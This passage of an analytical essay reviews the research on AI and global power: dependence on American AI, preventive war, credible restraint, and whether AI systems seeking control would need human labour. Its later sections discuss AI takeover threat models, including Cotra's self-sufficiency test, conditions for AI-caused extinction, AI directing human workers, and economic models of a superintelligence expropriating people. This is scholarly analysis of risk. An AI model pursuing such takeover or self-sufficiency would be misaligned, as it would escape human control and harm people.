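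Leicht warns such countries against trying to become self-sufficient in AI. A government that shut out American models would leave its companies with worse tools than their competitors, and would then have to protect those companies and, later, their customers. South Korea and Taiwan sheltered young industries and later returned to world markets, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time. He advises governments to offer land, electricity and political support for American data centres in return for guaranteed access, and to hold on to things AI still depends on, such as South Korean memory chips or German and Japanese manufacturing.

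Washington would hurt its own interests by breaking a bargain over data centres that American companies had already paid for. The host country would still be the weaker side, and Leicht acknowledges that his advice involves deep dependence and a degree of submission. But the rest of the world benefits if a country like Germany or South Korea keeps its bottleneck, because the leading country then has something to lose by cutting itself off.

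Poorer countries control fewer bottlenecks. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, 2026) compared the jobs people do in 141 countries with what AI can do, and found rich countries much more exposed than poor ones. Countries can also be exposed indirectly. Jobs in Tajikistan are less exposed than average, but workers in Russia send home money worth 37 per cent of Tajikistan's output, and Russia is very exposed.

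Poor countries may also be slow to get the benefits. In *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, a robot that replaces one worker costs $50,000 a year. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, and loses a great deal in Malawi's capital, Lilongwe, where the worker costs $2,000. The delay before a poor country automates is

delay = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

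If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in the developing world than in the leading country, and their cost halves every three years, the developing world automates about ten years later. That delay leaves average incomes there at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been.

Even that may be too hopeful, because it assumes that every country eventually catches up. Rasmus Andersen, commenting on a draft, pointed out that the few countries that have caught up began by exporting goods made with cheap labour, and robots may take over that work. But if robots turn out to be poor at physical jobs, countries with many young workers could specialise in them, and the leading countries would still need those workers.

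So far, American policy seems aimed at exporting AI rather than outgrowing everyone in isolation. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a January 2026 report, describes the administration's aim as "global dominance through technology exports". It also compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and discusses whether AI will divide the world economy in the same way. CADE's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence* summarises the report's finding that gaps between countries are likely to widen, with the United States gaining most. Selling AI abroad makes customers dependent in the way Hirschman described, but it also spreads the technology, which a country trying to outgrow the world would have to prevent.

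### What rivals might do beforehand

A government that expects a rival to outgrow it faces a severe form of Fearon's commitment problem. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider whether this fear could cause a preventive war. They see reasons to doubt it: leaders may dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction until it arrives, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and bombing data centres would be extraordinarily dangerous because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues also think an AI race makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

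Nuclear weapons might make a desperate attack unnecessary. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States still cannot dominate either. Davidson agreed that he should have addressed this, but replied that a country so far ahead would probably find a way eventually to destroy or block its rivals' weapons. A rival that believed this would have to act before it lost its deterrent.

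Other countries could also refuse to supply the leader, which is much less dangerous than attacking it. Sytsma tested a package of measures that slowed the leader's research and limited its hardware, starting when the leader was already five times richer than the follower. The strongest measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases where the lead had come from investment and experience, but in only 12 per cent where AI was improving itself. Acting much earlier against self-improving AI still succeeded only about a quarter of the time.

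Suppliers would therefore have to act before they had proof that the leader was pulling away. If they were wrong, they would lose their best customer for nothing. Cutting off the leader's chips could also increase the danger, because the leader might speed up its drive for self-sufficiency or try to seize the foreign factories, as Japan seized oil fields in Southeast Asia after the oil embargo of 1941.

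### Whether a leader could reassure them

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. A public promise would do little to reassure them, because governments usually keep such promises to avoid damaging later dealings with other countries, and a dominant country might no longer care about those dealings. Its intentions could also change with new leaders or with the experience of having so much power.

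Spending money to show good faith does not solve the problem, because a government that secretly intended to dominate would have at least as much reason to pay as an honest one. It too would want to avoid being attacked before it was ready. The cost has to fall only on a government that breaks its word, and it has to be large enough to deter that government. If an aggressive government values dominance at 100, the threat of forfeiting a deposit of 30 will not stop it from attacking. AI-driven growth could also make a deposit that looks enormous today trivial.

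Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips as a deposit in a country it does not control and run them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. This would deliberately replace some of the economic dependence that automation had removed. The data centres that Leicht wants other countries to host might serve the same purpose. An aggressive United States could try to recapture the chips, but it would have to do so while attacking its main target, which is harder than attacking one country alone.

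Building AI systems that refuse to help subjugate other countries would be a stronger guarantee. But developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably, and foreign governments would find refusal very hard to verify, because they would have to inspect the systems they knew about and confirm that there were no secret ones. Even an AI that refused every hostile request might invent something an army could use.

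Partial reassurance may be enough to avert a preventive war, because rivals will be unsure whether AI can bring dominance, whether the United States will achieve it, and whether it would abuse that dominance. Suppose a rival's leaders see a 40 per cent chance that the United States becomes dominant and a 50 per cent chance that it would then destroy their state, which makes a 20 per cent risk overall. If they put the risk that a preventive war would destroy their state at 15 per cent, they have a reason to attack. If reassurance lowered their 50 per cent estimate to 25 per cent, the overall risk would fall to 10 per cent, and waiting would be safer than attacking.

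The United States would have to put such measures in place while it still needed other countries. Chips held abroad would hardly restrain it once it could build as many at home within a few months.

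## Whether AI systems would need to trade with people

A government that used AI to dominate other countries would still have its own people to govern, but AI systems that sought control for themselves might eventually not need people at all. For now, AI systems depend on people to mine minerals, make chips and keep power stations running. How much this would restrain them depends on how long they need human work and whether they would still gain from it once they could survive without it.

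### What a self-sufficient AI population would have to do

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, suggests a way to tell when AI systems would no longer need to trade with people. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), an AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Cotra counts the chips, power stations, factories and robots as part of that population.

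AI systems would need constant work just to stay switched on. Robots would have to maintain the power supply and the data centres, and replace parts as they wore out. The AI systems could grow at first by improving their software so that more copies fitted on the same chips. Once no more copies would fit, robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print circuits on the wafers, and build more data centres and power stations. In the long run, the AI systems would also have to find new materials as old ones ran out, cope with their own pollution and protect themselves from geomagnetic storms.

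Cotra's test depends on what robots and factories exist, as well as on how capable the AI is. If people still did all the repairs on the power grid, even a brilliant AI might lose its electricity before it could build robots to do the repairs instead.

Until AI systems could carry on without people, killing everyone would mean destroying themselves too. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by Michael Vermeer of RAND, lists this ability among four things AI would need in order to cause human extinction. The other three are extinction as a goal, control of systems such as weapons or chemical plants, and the ability both to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing. Vermeer's team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but not impossible.

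### A takeover that keeps people at work

AI systems that needed human labour would have a reason to keep workers alive, but only a weak reason not to rule them. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still did important physical jobs. The occupiers Liberman studied also kept control of people whose labour they used, when they were ruthless enough. In a reply to Vermeer, Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* points out that an AI already in control could order people to do what it needed, and would be in no hurry to become self-sufficient.

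Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, discuss a halfway stage in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would refuse. He expects this arrangement would need far more than a thousand people, perhaps tens of millions, because the work is spread across so many places. For example, somebody would have to be at a mine in Chile if a machine part used metal from there.

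Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. She would like researchers to measure the number and track how it falls. Tens of millions of workers could stop the AI systems by going on strike, and no ruler could easily watch them all. If the number fell to a few hundred, prisoners or willing helpers could keep the systems running.

Depending on AI could also make people less of a threat to it. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans responds to the fear that a superintelligence would kill everyone to avoid being shut down. He argues that people would be unlikely to threaten a superintelligence they found valuable, since they refuse even to slow AI development because it is worth so much to them. This is a fair point about AI as a whole, but companies regularly replace one AI system with a better one, so a particular system could still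 be in danger. Gans's argument also addresses only attacks in self-defence, and an AI might instead seize power to gain resources.

An AI might instead reduce its dependence on people without confronting anyone. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes machines that build an industrial base away from Earth, for example on Mars. They could rely on people for some precision parts at first and learn to make more of them over time. As they did, they would have less to lose from a break with people, so the restraint would weaken gradually rather than end on a particular date.

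### How soon people could become unnecessary

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at under 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee's doubts come largely from reporting on robots that worked but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. They needed no great technical breakthrough, yet they are still uncommon, probably because maintenance costs too much for such a low-margin business. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable humanoid prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable robots.

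He does not think such a prototype exists. Today's humanoid robots can dance, but they struggle to pick up a fragile object without crushing it because they lack a human hand's touch sensors and fine control. They also wear out. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a broken elbow motor is of little use, whereas a human body heals small injuries by itself and can work for decades.

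Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, and better AI could make these robots much more useful. She also considers a scenario that needs few conventional robots, in which a superintelligence directs laboratory work and develops tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that AI companies will have trained their systems on much of this work by then, because chip factories cannot keep up with demand and automating them would be very profitable. She adds that the systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

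The delivery robots are weak evidence about chip factories, since AI companies would pay far more for extra chips than students pay for sandwich delivery. Lee's argument about repair is harder to answer. A factory can run well with machines doing 99 per cent of the work and a person doing the rest. Its owner may have little reason to automate the last 1 per cent, but a self-sufficient AI population would need that automated too.

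Other forecasts differ mostly in how quickly factories could start producing robots. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of his views, Kokotajlo expects superintelligent systems to create a robot economy within months by converting car factories, as governments did in wartime. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect a more gradual start because people would have to help build the first general-purpose robots.

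People could lose their importance as investors before they lost it as workers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which income from machines and AI can pay for further automation without any savings from human wages. An economy could reach that point while some essential jobs still needed people. Households could then no longer slow automation by saving less, but workers could still slow it by refusing to work.

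### Whether AI could manage with a simpler chip industry

Lee's vanished chip workers would matter less if AI didn't need most of what they knew. Companies accepted great complexity in today's supply chain to make chips cheaply. An AI that cared less about cost might choose electron-beam lithography, which draws circuits with a narrow beam of electrons. This method can draw finer lines than ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and the equipment is much easier to build, but it is very slow.

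Suppose an electron-beam machine took ten hours to finish a wafer, while an ASML machine finished 150 an hour. Matching one ASML machine would take 1,500 of the simpler ones. No chip company would fill square kilometres of warehouses with them, but an AI with cheap robots and no competitors might. An AI that did so would no longer depend on ASML, the dependence that Pham and Scholten think would stop China from running captured Taiwanese plants.

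In the most optimistic version of this idea, even a small AI population could survive if all humans died. It could collect chips from homes and data centres, run them on solar panels that last about 30 years, and use crude robots to build and repair more robots. It would then have decades to work out how to make new chips.

The main objection is that the power grid would fail within days, and most data centres would fail with it. An AI with its own solar panels could avoid this only if the few chips they powered were enough for the thinking required. The first AI capable of such a project may well need a large data centre. Another objection is that electron beams would simplify only the printing of circuits. The AI would still have to purify silicon, make the chemicals, and etch and layer the wafers, all of which involve tacit knowledge.

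With a simpler supply chain, an AI could therefore become self-sufficient much earlier than if it had to reproduce today's chip industry, but building that supply chain would probably take years. People would have a chance to notice the work and stop it, unless the AI was already in control.

### Why a superintelligence might take only a share

An AI that could survive without people might still be richer with them. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes between "adequacy", when machines can barely keep an industry going without people, and "supremacy", when the industry would produce more if people left. At supremacy, people's work is no longer worth the food they eat and the trouble of dealing with them. An AI population could become self-sufficient long before supremacy, and until it reached supremacy, it would lose output by killing its human workers.

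The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks how an AI would treat people if their work was still valuable to it. The AI in his model gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which people own. If a government can punish theft, and punishing it leaves people better off than tolerating it, the AI will buy the zinc. Thompson then assumes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish, and looks for other reasons it might hold back.

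**People can move to a rival.** Suppose several equally strong AIs each control a territory. If one takes everything, people move part of their production to another that takes less. The AI must choose between taking everything once and taking a smaller share every year. Let S be what it gets from taking everything in the first year, *s* what it gets in each later year after people have left, and T what it gets each year if it takes only a share. If δ is the value it puts today on a unit of zinc next year, it will take only a share when

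δ(S − *s*) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, *s* is 20 and T is 60, the condition becomes 80δ ≥ 40, so the AI holds back if δ is at least 0.5. At a δ of 0.9, taking a share forever is worth 600 to the AI, compared with 280 for taking everything at once.

This protection works only if people can leave, the AIs neither collude nor conquer one another, and a rival will offer better terms. If human output were negligible, no rival would bother to attract people. If people used more land and energy than their work was worth, each AI would prefer them to live under a different one.

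**A ruler gains from what its subjects produce.** Thompson argues that even if one AI ruled everyone and people had nowhere else to go, it would take only a share, because it would own the proceeds of all future human work. He borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who called such a stake an "encompassing interest". The same condition applies, but here *s* is low because people who have lost everything have neither the means nor a reason to produce much.

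Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers favour training AI to care only about the near future, to discourage it from seeking power. Thompson warns that this could backfire by making a powerful AI more predatory, whereas a patient ruler might even commit to a fixed tax rate so that people would invest more. But he accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery. A patient owner would give slaves food, health care and education only as far as these increased what it could take from them.

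The argument depends on Thompson's assumption that output stays lower after the theft, so that *s* is less than T. A superintelligence with robots could make that assumption false by using the land and energy itself. Suppose it spends heavily on replacing people in the first year and so gets only 30, but 80 a year after that.

| What the ruler does | First year | Each later year | Better than taxing if δ is |
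|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes people | 60 | 60 | |
| Takes everything and lets output collapse | 100 | 20 | below 0.5 |
| Replaces people with machines | 30 | 80 | above 0.6 |

A patient ruler now has more reason to replace people than to tax them. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, it values replacement at 750 and taxation at 600. Thompson finds the ruler's long life reassuring, but here it gives the ruler more years to benefit from replacing people.

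Low output alone would not change Thompson's condition, because S, *s* and T would all shrink together, but the cost of keeping people alive would not shrink with them. If the tax fell from 60 to 0.6 while people occupied land and used power worth 5 a year to the AI, the AI would lose 4.4 a year by keeping them alive.

**People can refuse to produce.** In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no reason to care about later years. People know it would steal any surplus, so they produce only what they need to live on. The AI can then leave them alone or pay them in advance for zinc. Thompson adapts this from Peter Leeson's work on people who traded with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

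Suppose buying zinc from people is worth E to the AI and ignoring them is worth I. The AI will pay in advance if β, the value it puts on a unit delivered later, is at least I/E. With E at 50 and I at 40, β must be at least 0.8. If the AI could get 55 by sending its robots to mine elsewhere, β would have to be at least 1.1, so even a perfectly patient AI would not pay. Thompson would then expect it to ignore people and leave them at subsistence, but an AI that needed their land would not leave them even a subsistence living.

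The refusal to produce also has to be collective. Thompson treats humanity as one player, but an AI could reward the first communities that agreed to produce. He also assumes that an AI can take goods but cannot force anyone to work, which is hard to reconcile with his remarks on slavery. An AI strong enough to defeat every government could probably punish people for producing too little.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. His model supports this only while people are worth more to the AI than the resources they use. He briefly considers a self-sufficient AI and suggests that it would have little reason to steal, though it might harm people through side effects such as pollution. People could pay it to stop. But such an AI might still want land and energy, and people whose work it did not need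 would have little to pay it with.

### Why comparative advantage does not protect people

Thompson expects human work to keep some value because of comparative advantage, the principle that a country can gain from trade even when its partner is better at producing everything. An AI might be better than people at making zinc, but its computing power could be worth more in designing spacecraft, so it would leave the zinc to them.

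In the coal and wheat example, Country A still gained 20 tonnes of wheat a year from trade after robots had made it ten times as productive, and Country B gained too. Suppose that A has run out of land, and that B's land has room for 100 more robots, each able to produce 4 tonnes a year. If A seized B's land, those robots would produce 400 tonnes a year. Even if they cost the equivalent of 100 tonnes a year to build and run, A would gain 300 tonnes a year from conquest, compared with 20 from trade. B's people would be left with nothing. If A still had plenty of good land, it could put the extra robots there and would gain little by attacking, so the danger grows as land and energy become scarce.

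In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same argument about sunlight. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the sun's output, so a superintelligence that captured the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth its share. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would need a reason to pay. Trade would give the AI a reason to spare the sunlight only if people could use it to make something worth more to the AI than what the AI could make with the same light.

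Yudkowsky assumes that at least one superintelligence will keep wanting more energy however much it has. An AI content with a few power stations would not need Earth's sunlight, but he thinks companies are unlikely to stop at building one, because they profit most from systems that work relentlessly at hard problems.

The theory of comparative advantage also assumes that both sides can refuse to trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that in the standard example, a country that dislikes the terms can go back to supplying itself. Horses never had that choice, and a conquered people may not either, because the conqueror can take their land, their labour or both.

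Even without a conqueror, the theory of comparative advantage only determines who should do which job. It doesn't guarantee that the pay is enough to live on. If an AI can do a job for $1 a day, a person can't charge much more for the same work, even if food costs $3 a day. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that the number of horses has fallen by 40 per cent worldwide since 1890, and by 90 per cent in Europe.

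A large gap in power does not by itself rule out trade. *Comparative advantage and AI* argues that people take what they want from ants instead of trading with them, but a commenter replied that the obstacle is communication, not power. People would gladly supply mosquitoes with stored blood if the mosquitoes agreed to stop biting, since that would be easier than exterminating them. People and AI systems can make agreements, so they do not face that obstacle. The comparison is less helpful for judging whether an AI would gain more from trade than from removing people. Feeding mosquitoes would take few resources, whereas people occupy much of the planet's good land, and an AI that removed them would need to make the effort only once to keep the land for good.

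Countries have had better reasons to trade than a superintelligence might. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* observes that most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would need time and effort to win over or rebuild. Brooks similarly argued that an invader of an advanced economy needs its engineers' knowledge and willing cooperation. An AI that already had its own robots and better engineers would lose little by driving the human engineers away.

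People could even lose access to energy and food through the market. Am I Stronger Yet's *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes the economist Noah Smith, who warns that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or food. He expects most governments to prevent this by taxing those owners or limiting how much energy AI may use. After an AI takeover, people would no longer control the governments that could impose these measures.
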